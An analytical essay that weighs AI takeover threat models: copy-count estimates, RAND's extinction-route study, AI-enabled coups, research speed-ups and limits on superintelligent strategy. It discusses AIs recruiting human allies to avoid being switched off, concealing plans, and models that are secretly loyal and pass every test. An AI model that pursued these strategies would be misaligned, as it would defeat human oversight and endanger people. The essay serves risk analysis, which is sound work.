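Karnofsky assumed that training the AI would take 10³⁰ operations and that running each copy would take 10¹⁴ per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the amount of computation used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. He took the figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing human-level AI would need, and adjusted them for AI arriving around 2036. He treated 300 million as a starting point because the copies could earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to run on less of it.

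The number depends heavily on both inputs. If developers reach human-level AI with 10²⁸ operations, a hundredth of what Karnofsky assumed, the same number of operations would run only 3 million copies for a year. The count falls just as far if each copy needs a hundred times more computation to run. That could easily happen, because developers now get some of their best results by having a model do more computation before it answers. So if human-level AI arrives early, or needs a lot of computation to match an expert, there would at first be far fewer copies than Karnofsky estimated.

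According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, the world's AI computing power has reached the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough to run ten copies at the computing power Karnofsky assumes for each, so all of them together could run 200 million copies at once. They would need about a year and a half to complete his training run. Existing hardware is therefore nearly enough to run his population of copies, though nobody yet has the system itself.

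Estimates based on actual models are lower. *Compute as People*, a blog post, estimates that half an hour on an H100 replaces about an hour of expert work, on the subset of tasks that models could already do. Assuming a world supply of about 4 million H100s at the end of 2024, that gives 8 million workers, compared with roughly a billion human knowledge workers. At the same rate, 20 million chips would give 40 million. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) compared the text OpenAI's systems process each day with the amount a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. They estimate about 7 million digital workers in one place and "tens of millions" in another, both only for a narrow set of tasks.

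No single developer has all the chips. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used about a tenth of them, or slightly more, around the end of 2025. Some forecasters expect a developer's share of chips to matter less as software improves. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power.

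### Whether numbers are enough

Even if Karnofsky's count is right, it is less clear that a large population of AIs would win. He says a group with human-like skills, a population comparable to ours and the aim of overpowering us would be "a civilization-level problem". But the conquerors Kokotajlo describes were vastly outnumbered, and many governments today rule far more people than they could control by force if everyone resisted at once. The side with more people often loses because it can't coordinate. If 168 Spaniards could control an empire through its emperor, a few hundred engineers might control a very large population of AIs through the power supply.

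Karnofsky asks what would happen if, for some strange reason, people kept building AIs that cooperate with each other to overthrow humanity. Assuming this cooperation is a reasonable way to study capability separately from motive, but it gives the AIs something that human revolutionaries almost never have. Copies of one model might find it easier to cooperate than people do, since they have the same training and perhaps the same aims. But they might also all make the same mistake, or all report the plot when someone asks the right question.

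Karnofsky has a good answer to the objection that software can't hurt anyone. He imagines a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation and can reach it only through the internet. Most of us would worry about them, and Karnofsky thinks we should worry about AIs for the same reason. AIs could earn money and find human allies, and they might eventually operate robots and weapons that people had connected to them.

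The comparison with another planet leaves out the fact that we could not switch off its inhabitants. Karnofsky accepts that AIs on servers would be vulnerable to being switched off, but he expects a large enough number of them to find a way around this, for example by getting allies to hold property on their behalf. His argument therefore depends on whether AIs could find and keep such allies, just as Cortés's conquest depended on finding and keeping his.

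### Extinction by means people already have

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, started from the destructive means that people already know about. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that the team assumed the AI was trying to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed using nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate.

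Vermeer's team set a very demanding standard, human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The team could find no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, because people are too numerous and too spread out.

The team could not say whether an engineered pandemic was likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction was that isolated communities would survive the first wave. Deliberate warming of the planet was stronger evidence against the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling such warming "a true extinction threat" and adding that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in bringing it about.

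In all three scenarios, according to Vermeer, the AI would fail unless it had four things:

- the aim of causing extinction, since none of these outcomes could happen by accident;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The last is where an AI differs most from a human attacker. Pizarro's men could eat what the Incas grew, but an AI needs electricity, replacement chips and people to maintain its power supply and hardware. If it killed those people before it had machines to replace them, it would stop running.

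*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND tested the wrong outcome, because people who take power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The reply says that the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, so one death for every 8,000 inhabitants of the country was enough. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later.

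Rotterdam is a poor measure of how little force it takes to make a country surrender. The German army had invaded four days before the bombing, had overrun much of the country and was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch surrendered because of what the Germans could still do, and an AI would have to have, or convincingly fake, a comparable threat. But the distinction between control and extinction is right, and it weakens RAND's fourth requirement a great deal, because an AI seeking control can leave people running the power stations.

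The Observatory also correctly objects that nothing confines an advanced AI to three methods that people have already thought of, so RAND's scenarios cannot set an upper limit on what such an AI could do. A commenter under the reply asked why, in that case, the critics had not described a fourth method. Neither side can do much about this, because the critics are worried about threats that nobody has described, and RAND cannot examine those.

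### Hands, signatures and trust

An AI would lack some of what Cortés had, including a body, a sword and a claim to speak for a king. Kokotajlo concedes that the claim to represent a large state may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro their first audiences. Cortés's expedition was illegal, but nobody from the Spanish authorities had yet arrived to say so when the Aztec emperor first received him. An AI can impersonate someone online, but a head of government who receives a strange message can call the supposed sender. Courts also generally do not let software own a building or sign a lease.

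People can supply all of this. An AI can pay a person to rent the building, or to sit in the meeting. The trouble with recruits is that each of them might go to the police. If every recruit independently has a chance p of exposing the plan, the chance that n recruits all keep quiet is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each recruit has a 1% chance of exposing the secret, a group of 5 keeps it 95% of the time, a group of 100 keeps it 37% of the time, and a group of 500, about as many as landed with Cortés, keeps it less than 1% of the time. Real recruits are not independent. Many would never learn whom they were working for, which makes exposure less likely, and once one of them talks, others tend to follow. Still, the risk of exposure grows with the number of recruits, which is why most people who plan to seize power involve few others until the last moment.

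Money is probably the easiest item to replace, since an AI with the skills of a good programmer or trader can earn it online. Trust is harder because it usually takes time and a record of keeping one's word. But people already trust AI systems with their email, code and company accounts, with far fewer assurances than they would want from a stranger. An AI deployed inside a bank or a ministry has far more access at the start than Cortés did.

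What people have already done is most reliable as a minimum for the parts of a plan that they carried out by writing, calculating and talking at a distance, and for an AI that people have already let into the relevant institutions. It overstates what an AI could do when the plan depended on armed people being physically present, on someone holding legal office, or on followers who knew their leader personally. In those cases, the historical example shows only what the AI could do after it had found people to act for it.

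An AI could also face stronger opposition than people did. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the transmission of airborne infections by a factor of 4, immediate detection and isolation by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he considers enough to stop even measles from spreading. He adds that with enough monitoring, a disease could hardly spread round the world unnoticed.

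In a world that had installed the defensive equipment, past epidemics would no longer be a minimum for what an AI could cause. That equipment has not been installed yet, and an AI that acted before then would face roughly today's defences. The equipment therefore helps defenders only if they start installing it early.

### Coups without soldiers

The most troubling cases may be those in which an AI and a person each supply what the other lacks. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined these in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Seizing a government has traditionally required the cooperation of many people. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, interior minister and head of the KGB, who together commanded nearly all the armed force in the country, joined a coup in Moscow. Elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

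Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to her and pass every test until the army deploys them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan and outmanoeuvre everyone else. The number of people who must keep the secret, n in the formula, falls from thousands to a handful. The human plotters already have the offices, the budgets and the right to give orders, so it hardly matters that an AI lacks them.

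It is less certain who would be in charge afterwards. One commenter under *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person who attempts such a coup makes it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter has to trust the AI with the whole operation and can't easily use other people to control it. The commenter admitted that it would be somewhat good news if the AIs took the country and then handed it over as instructed, because that would suggest that their makers had managed to align them.

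Developers could also restore the obstacle. Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, checking them for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best ones so that nobody has a monopoly. An AI that refused an unlawful order would be doing what the troops in Moscow did. But those troops could each decide separately, so a plotter had to win over many of them. In an army of ten thousand copies of one model, swaying one copy may well mean swaying them all, and whoever trained the model has already had the chance to do that.

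## Converting an AI's speed and numbers into human terms

Karnofsky compared his 300 million AI copies with the world's working-age population, as though each copy were one person. But software on fast enough hardware might finish a day's work in an hour, and it can run through the night. It might also have ideas that no person would have. To find the human counterpart of an AI population, we need to know how many people it would take to do the same work, how long they would need, and whether any number of people could do it.

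### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated these advantages into three forms in his book *Superintelligence*, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to one of the book's chapters. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence may be no faster than a person, but it can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, much as people can do things that other animals can't. In *Collective superintelligence*, Leo and Pablo, two editors of an online encyclopaedia, add that a group qualifies as the second form only if it as a whole vastly outperforms every existing cognitive system across many general fields, so being large isn't enough.

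An AI's speed converts into time and its numbers convert into people. A mind that runs at a hundred times human speed does a century of thinking in a calendar year. But people and time are not interchangeable. In the reading guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, someone who works ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. For the same reason, half a million ordinary researchers would not be a substitute for Arbital's fifty fast copies on a long proof, although the person-years are the same.

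The guide concludes that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at almost anything. The only exception it considers is when a group's members have different knowledge and approaches, but even then a fast mind could try the approaches one after another. Large organisations are also slow to react. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop in a large chain, an employee may stop the thief, but no faster than anyone else would. The chain did its skilled planning months earlier, when it decided where to put its staff.

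The quality of an AI's thinking is much harder to convert into human terms. In principle, a person with pencil and paper can carry out any calculation that a computer can, one step at a time. But at one operation a second, a person would need about three million years to work through the 10¹⁴ operations that Karnofsky allows for one second of an AI's thinking, and might not understand the answer. This conversion therefore doesn't show what people could actually achieve.

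Differences between people suggest that quality can matter much more than numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues. A hundred average researchers might publish as many papers as one top researcher and still never have the idea that made the top researcher famous. Any estimate that expresses an AI's abilities as a number of researchers should therefore specify which researchers it means, and no number may be enough to match a mind well beyond the best of them.

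Bostrom adds that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others. A large population of fast but ordinary minds might design a cleverer one, after which a count of human equivalents would no longer be valid.

### A million copies in researcher-years

For the first two forms, the conversion is simple:

researcher-years per year = copies × speed × (hours each copy runs / hours a researcher works)

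A million copies of an AI, each working at ten times human speed, would do 48.7 million researcher-years of work every year. This assumes the copies run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a human researcher works about 1,800. The difference in hours accounts for nearly a factor of five, which is easy to forget when comparing a number of copies with a number of employees.

According to the United Nations, the world had 1,420 researchers per million people in 2022, or about 11 million in a population of 8 billion. The figure counts full-time equivalents, which is the right unit for this comparison. Our World in Data's *Researchers in R&D per million people* (2026) explains that statisticians divide the hours a person spends on research by the hours in a normal working year, so a professor who teaches half the time counts as half a researcher. The count covers every subject, including the humanities.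 The million copies would therefore supply a little over four times as much research labour as all the world's researchers combined, and a much larger multiple of the labour in any one field if they all worked on it.

The result is as uncertain as its inputs. If a million copies run at fifty times human speed, as AI 2027 projects, the result rises to 243 million researcher-years. Karnofsky's 300 million copies at human speed would give about 1.5 billion.

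The date matters even more, and far more than whether a researcher is assumed to work 1,800 hours a year or 2,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AIs developers can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because each year the computing needed to run one falls tenfold and the hardware available grows two and a half times. If developers began with 100,000 AIs as good as human experts, and the trend held, the AIs would outnumber ten million human researchers in about seventeen months. At fivefold growth, the rate in their most cautious scenario, it would take just under three years.

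*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines superintelligence by this sort of comparison. At a minimum, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer. The system should also finish in a tenth of the time or less.

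Fifty thousand experts working for ten years put in 500,000 researcher-years. The million copies would do that much work in under four days, but this doesn't show that they meet the definition, which requires better results than the experts', not just as many hours. Genewein and his colleagues still think it would be hard not to call millions or billions of human-level systems superintelligent if each ran orders of magnitude faster than a person. That seems reasonable for problems that can be solved by sustained work. Whether it holds for "virtually all" tasks, as the definition also requires, depends on how much extra labour improves results.

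### When more researchers add less

Two researchers who don't know about each other's work may make the same discovery, and the second one has added nothing. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. A common way to model it is to raise the number of researchers to a power λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

research output ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

Adding the copies' 48.7 million researcher-years to the 11 million that people already supply multiplies total labour by 5.3. Output then rises by a factor of 3.2 if λ is 0.7, but only 2.3 if λ is 0.5. These values of λ are illustrative. The discount for duplicated work should apply to the number of copies, not their speed, because a researcher who thinks ten times faster doesn't duplicate her own work.

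Some people think the discount is far larger. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* used four lists to count important advances in science and technology. Advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists, the commenter guessed, rose by about as much. The commenter concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing, because other scientists have no time to read most of what the new ones write.

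A physicist in the same thread argued instead that the problems had become harder. The first experiment on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, won a Nobel Prize and needed little more than a flake of the material and a few wires. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking flawless sheets with an insulating layer between them and then destroying the surface they rested on. The physicist had done one of the easy experiments, and nobody else could be the first to do it. The physicist also asked whether science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, a good question for anyone who thinks extra scientists are useless.

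A third participant pointed out that the counts fit both explanations. The two explanations have very different implications for AI, though. AIs may largely escape the slowdown if it happens because people can't keep up with one another's work, since AIs can read several books in seconds and one copy can pass what it has learned to the others without writing it up. But if science slows down because the easy discoveries have already been made, AIs will also have only the harder ones left to make.

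AIs may also have a version of the first problem that people don't. Human teams gain a lot from members who have trained in different fields and disagree with each other. Genewein and his colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical models can benefit in the same way. If a million copies all think of the same experiment first, they have together done only as much thinking as one researcher.

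### Steps that cannot be hurried

The other discount applies to speed. A biologist who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the cells to grow, and a one-week culture would seem to her to take nineteen years.

Suppose a project takes people one unit of time. A share p of it goes on physical steps whose length doesn't depend on how fast anyone thinks, and the rest is thinking. An AI that thinks k times faster shortens only the second part, so the project now takes p + (1 − p)/k, and the overall speed-up is

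1 / (p + (1 − p)/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Physical share of the project (p) | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 909 |

If waiting takes up a fraction p of a project, a mind that thinks k times faster can't speed the project up by more than a factor of 1/p, however large k is. When a tenth of the project is waiting, a mind a thousand times faster finishes it about ten times sooner, and making the mind ten times faster again saves almost no more time. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that superintelligences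 running on existing hardware could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people. They may be right, but the exact figure hardly matters for work that involves more than thinking.

The formula treats p as fixed, but a clever agent would try to reduce it. It could run experiments in parallel, replace some with simulations, and choose the rest carefully so that it needed fewer. If the AI also got through the physical steps five times faster, then with p at 10% and k at 1,000, the speed-up would rise from 9.9 to about 48. Arguments about how fast an AI could do research are therefore mostly about how many physical steps it could skip or shorten.

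Software is close to the favourable extreme. Genewein and his colleagues mention a recent project in which AI ported Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun has about 500,000 lines of code, and the port took less than two weeks. An engineer who rewrote and checked 200 lines a day would need about eleven years. Twenty engineers who never slowed one another down would need just under seven months.

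We can't tell from the elapsed time alone how much of this was due to speed and how much to numbers, since a few very fast programmers or many slower ones could have done the work in two weeks. But the elapsed time does show that very little of the job was unavoidable waiting. A port is an especially easy case because the old program already does what the new one has to do, and a computer can compare the two without laboratory work. Designing a new program that customers like would mean waiting for customers to try it. The port was also expensive enough that Genewein and his colleagues list it among the things AI can currently do only at a high computing cost, though they expect such costs to fall at least fourfold a year.

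Even in AI research, a digital researcher working at superhuman speed would have to wait for models to train to find out whether an idea works, and Genewein and his colleagues expect these experiments to get larger. It would have to wait even longer for anyone to manufacture a better chip.

### Molecular nanotechnology: days or years

Nanotechnology has produced the widest disagreement about p. Chemists normally make materials by mixing molecules under the right conditions and letting them react. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) works out what people could build if they could instead put atoms directly where they wanted them, a process he called mechanosynthesis. One design is a gear of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. The book is exploratory engineering, and Drexler often chose parts he could analyse over parts that would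 work better. His computers, for example, use sliding diamond rods because in 1992 their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electronics at the same scale. Even so, his figures imply microscopic factories that could double in number every hour.

Drexler seems to have thought that human scientists could develop nanotechnology within his lifetime if they tried hard enough. One forum commenter reads Yudkowsky as accepting this and adding that a superintelligence would do research several orders of magnitude faster, so that thirty years of work would take a few days. On this reading, the two agree about nanotechnology, and any disagreement between them is about superintelligence.

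Doing a thirty-year programme in three days requires a speed-up of about 3,650 times. By the formula, even a mind that thinks infinitely fast could achieve this only if p were below 0.03%, because all the physical work the AI couldn't avoid would have to fit into those three days.

Another commenter in the same discussion, who has followed Drexler's work and was careful to say that this was not Drexler's own estimate, doubted that AI would speed up nanotechnology more than tenfold. That corresponds to a p of about 10%, or three years out of the thirty. The commenter gave several reasons:

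- The first systems that anyone could build would probably need unusually pure ingredients and break down often, so there would have to be several generations of them before they were much use.
- Many experiments have to happen one after another, either because one needs the product of the last or because random noise makes the result hard to predict.
- Checking whether an experiment worked is slow, since the instruments that can see things this small are extremely sensitive to vibration.

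If Hanson's estimate of one to three centuries is closer to the truth than thirty years, a tenfold speed-up would still leave one to three decades.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the case for a small p in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Placing atoms one at a time takes extremely small and precise tools, which nobody has. But every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that build whatever protein their genetic instructions specify, and proteins can in turn make other materials, such as bone and wood. So a designer could specify proteins that assemble a slightly better tool, use that tool to make a smaller and stronger one, and continue until the tools could handle individual atoms. Evolution would be unlikely to find this route because a half-finished tool is useless to the organism that carries it, but an engineer can plan past those stages.

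They conclude that the problem is "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that testing wouldn't need to take long. They call this a best guess and say their book's argument doesn't depend on it.

The part about proteins is persuasive about where to start, but less so about how long the rest would take. AlphaFold is the best evidence that thinking can replace laboratory work in this area, but it depended on an archive of measurements that people had already made in the laboratory. There is no comparable archive of experiments on building things atom by atom, so an AI might have to create one before it could predict as well there as AlphaFold does with proteins.

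The two sides would have to settle how many experiments a superintelligence could skip. Suppose the thirty-year programme includes a thousand experiments that each take a day and have to be done in order. They take 2.7 years, so p is 9% and the speed-up can't exceed eleven. If a superintelligence understood the chemistry so well that it needed only ten of the experiments, the waiting would shrink to ten days. Skipping the other 990 takes better judgement, and a fast mind with ordinary judgement would still have to do them. The calculation therefore depends on quality as well as speed, even though quality has no human equivalent of its own.

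Some objections to nanotechnology don't depend on p. A commenter under *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an essay defending something close to Drexler's vision, recalled following attempts to build with diamond-like materials since the 1990s. The project struggled for years and then "petered out" because the surfaces were very hard to work with, as early critics from materials science had warned. According to an older argument, rigid gears and rods are the wrong idea at a scale where random motion constantly knocks molecules about, and self-assembling parts suit the physics better. More speed won't help if the designs can't work. The commenter wasn't reassured, though, and expected a superintelligence to find a much better route than Drexler's.

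Another participant argued that the first superintelligences might not be clever enough to design such machines on the chips available at the time. They would first have to build much more hardware, which could take many years. In that case, chip manufacturing belongs in p.

The same essay suggests robot factories that build more robot factories as a fallback, and quotes an estimate that their number could double every five weeks. At that rate, one factory becomes a million in about two years. But a commenter guessed that an ordinary machine shop would need around five years to reproduce all the parts of itself that it could make, with much of that time spent on repetitive work such as making screws. At that rate, one shop takes a century to become a million. Better designs could shorten either doubling time, but once a design exists, how fast the AI thinks doesn't affect how long the screws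 take to cut.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the same reasoning to technology as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years if it becomes as good as people at research and nobody agrees to slow it down.

They use a standard economic model in which discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and additional researchers partly duplicate one another's work. In this model, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires total research effort to grow 600-fold over the ten years, roughly doubling every year. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, so people alone would increase research effort only about 1.5 times over the decade. In the most cautious scenario for AI, developers cannot train larger models and AIs do not speed up their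 own improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times over the decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then allow for experiments and equipment. They round the 600 up to 1,000 and multiply it by ten, so that the requirement becomes 10,000. Their cautious scenario exceeds that a thousand times over. (At this point the essay gives ten billion as its lower estimate of AI growth, which doesn't match the ten million in its own scenario, but the conclusion survives either way.)

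The multiplication by ten assumes that more thinking can make up for slow experiments, but the speed-up formula does not. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up. If a tenth of the time that research takes today is unavoidable waiting, the speed-up stays just below tenfold, whether research effort grows 10,000 times or ten million times. The forecast can come true only if AI cuts the waiting to less than a tenth of today's total time.

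MacAskill and Moorhouse give good reasons to expect p to fall. AIs could reuse old data, rely on simulations in fields such as materials science, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on getting the most out of each experiment. Companies would have a strong incentive to build more laboratories, and eventually robots could run them. A fall from, say, 30% to below 10% doesn't sound outlandish. But these reasons don't show how quickly p would fall, since laboratories and robots take time to build.

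They also argue that the slowest fields don't limit the average. Even with no progress in medicine, there could be a century's worth of progress overall if mathematics and computer science advanced fast enough. This is true of an average, but it changes what the forecast means. Their list of advances between 1925 and 2025 includes penicillin, jet aircraft, nuclear power and high-yield crops. A decade with several centuries of progress in mathematics and ten years of progress in medicine might have the same average, but it would be very different to live through.

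People are also slow, so faster events would leave them less time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the last century had happened ten times faster, the first atomic bomb would have fallen three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They compare this to a century at normal speed in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, thought the American leadership would have chosen a different and much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

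For strategies that depend on governments, most of the time an AI can't shorten is spent waiting for people to make decisions. If decisions by delegates, ministers and legislatures took up nine tenths of the nine years of START negotiations, an AI that did all the drafting and analysis a thousand times faster would have saved less than eleven months.

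## Strategies that people could not foresee

Counting the researcher-years in an AI's work makes sense only if people know roughly what the work is. If the AI's best plan is something nobody has thought of, there is no human task to compare it with. This is a particular problem for setting a ceiling on what the AI could do, because that requires either a complete search of the AI's options or a physical law that forbids the outcome. People have one of these in some real situations, but not in most.

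### An air conditioner in the tenth century

The tenth-century observer who would cool a house with a stream would not recognise an air conditioner as a better answer, because its design relies on a link between pressure and temperature that the observer would not know about. A compressor squeezes a gas, which makes it hotter than the air outdoors, so it gives off heat there and turns into a liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow valve into a low-pressure section of pipe, where it evaporates, becomes colder than the room and absorbs heat from it. The gas then returns to the compressor.

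Someone who doesn't know how pressure affects temperature would see nothing in the drawing that looks cold. It shows no ice, stream or wind, and one end of the machine gets hot.

Arbital distinguishes strong uncontainability, in which an agent's best strategies would look like this to us, from ordinary uncontainability, in which we merely fail to think of everything the agent might do. Even a program that is less capable than people overall can be uncontainable in the ordinary sense, because it can surprise them by searching a part of the problem that they find hard to explore.

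The tenth-century observer could recognise the air conditioner as a solution if someone explained the physics or switched the machine on. The example is therefore about recognising a strategy in advance. Failing to do so matters little when people can easily test a strategy they don't understand, such as a new way of training a neural network, but it matters much more for something that happens only once, such as a coup.

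People can also fail to recognise a strategy that is easy to carry out. A tenth-century surgeon could have boiled his instruments before operating, and fewer of his patients would have died, but he knew nothing about bacteria and so had no reason to do it. An AI might similarly know of strategies that need no exotic machinery and look pointless to anyone watching.

Expertise doesn't always help people recognise a strategy. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy and was chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War. Leahy said that the atomic bomb "will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives". The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two inert pieces of material, each light enough for one person to carry, and nothing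 in the chemistry of explosives suggests that this would destroy a city. But the physicists who designed the bomb knew why it should work, and Leahy could have asked them. An AI is strongly uncontainable for humanity only if nobody has the missing facts, which is a much stronger condition than one expert lacking them.

### No closed list of moves

A domain is rich, relative to some intelligence, if it has too many possible strategies, arranged too irregularly, for that intelligence to find all the best ones, and if no one can prove from its known rules that a given event can't happen. The abstract game of chess meets the first condition for human players, but it is not fully rich because some events can be proved impossible from its rules. For example, a bishop that starts on a light square can never reach a dark one.

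A game of chess between two people in a room offers many more options. A player who badly wants to win can choose moves that her opponent tends to misjudge. She can annoy him, bribe him with candy or a promise to lose the next game, drug him, shoot him, or move a piece while he looks away. She can pay the referee, or tamper with the cameras so that he appears to have cheated. She can also find another way to get what she wanted from winning.

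Researchers once used an evolutionary algorithm to connect transistors, hoping for a circuit that would oscillate by itself. The algorithm instead produced a circuit that worked as a radio and picked up oscillations from nearby computers. The researchers had been thinking about the transistors and had not considered that the circuit could use electromagnetic signals in the room.

These examples show that real situations rarely have a closed list of moves, so nobody can claim to have ruled out every option. But they do not show that the missing moves are beyond people. A person wrote the list of ways to win at chess, so people can think of everything on it, and a careful referee could guard against most of it. People who apply the argument to AI claim only that any superintelligence has at least a one-in-three chance of having strategies we can't anticipate, unless its options are about as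 limited as those of a machine that only reports whether theorems are provable.

### Surprises from one age to the next

Another argument is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both had the same kind of brain. If people in every age so far have failed to foresee what later generations could do, it would be odd if we were the first to know all the laws that matter. The difference in ability between people and a superintelligence may also be larger than the difference between any two human generations.

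The comparison with the tenth century is a good reason to expect surprises of some kind, but a weak reason to expect any particular one. People have wanted perpetual motion machines and elixirs of immortality for centuries, and nobody has made either. People in the twentieth century also had a thousand more years of experiments to learn from than people in the tenth. A new AI would start with the data people already have, so the comparison works only to the extent that the AI can learn new things from existing data or run its own experiments.

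### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even knowing its final goals. A person who could predict all the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system. This contradicts the premise that the system is, by definition, smarter than any person.

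The proof rules out predicting every decision correctly, but not predicting some of them. When a chess program has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it with certainty. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people can do better than chance. The proof also applies only to a person working alone. Someone with a second copy of the program could give it the same position and see which move it makes, provided the program doesn't choose at random.

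People can also predict an agent's result without predicting its moves. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, knew it would try to win but didn't know where it would move. If they had known, they could have played at its level themselves. With a very capable agent, observers become more sure of the outcome even as they become less sure of the individual steps.

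In his paper, Yampolskiy surveys what people might be able to predict about a superintelligence. Bostrom expected one to spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Nielsen proposed excluding futures that break the laws of physics. Other researchers found that some systems follow simpler rules at a coarser scale, even though their detailed behaviour can't be calculated without running them.

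Yampolskiy's argument therefore implies a limit on what people can find, since they can't list all the agent's moves in advance, but no limit on what the agent can do. People might still recognise a good move when they saw it. Defenders can also use what remains predictable. An AI that wants more computing power may get it in a way nobody foresaw, but it will still need chips, which inspectors know how to look for.

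### Outcomes that physics forbids

The case for a ceiling is strongest where a well-tested law forbids the outcome. No chemical reaction turns lead into gold, because a lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus, a gold atom has 79, and chemical reactions only rearrange electrons. They involve a few electronvolts per atom, while changing the nucleus typically takes millions. A superintelligent chemist would fail at this just as medieval alchemists did. The law limits what anyone can execute, so being better at finding or recognising strategies doesn't help.

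The tenth century had no precisely tested theory of heat that later turned out to be false, so the argument from history gives little reason to think we are wrong about the law. In a 1996 talk, *The Triumph and Limitations of Quantum Field Theory*, the physicist David Gross described the theory behind modern particle physics as working over more than 60 orders of magnitude, from the Planck length to the edge of the universe. This is generous at the small end, since no experiment has come anywhere near the Planck length, but the tested range is still enormous.

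Undiscovered physics at very small scales would probably not matter to a chemist. *Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026) explains that most small-scale detail has little effect at larger scales, where a theory needs only a few parameters. For electricity and gravity, those parameters are the strength of the electromagnetic force and the masses of electrons and nuclei. An engineer can therefore build a bridge without knowing what happens inside a proton, and an AI that discovered something new there would be unlikely to build a better bridge with it.

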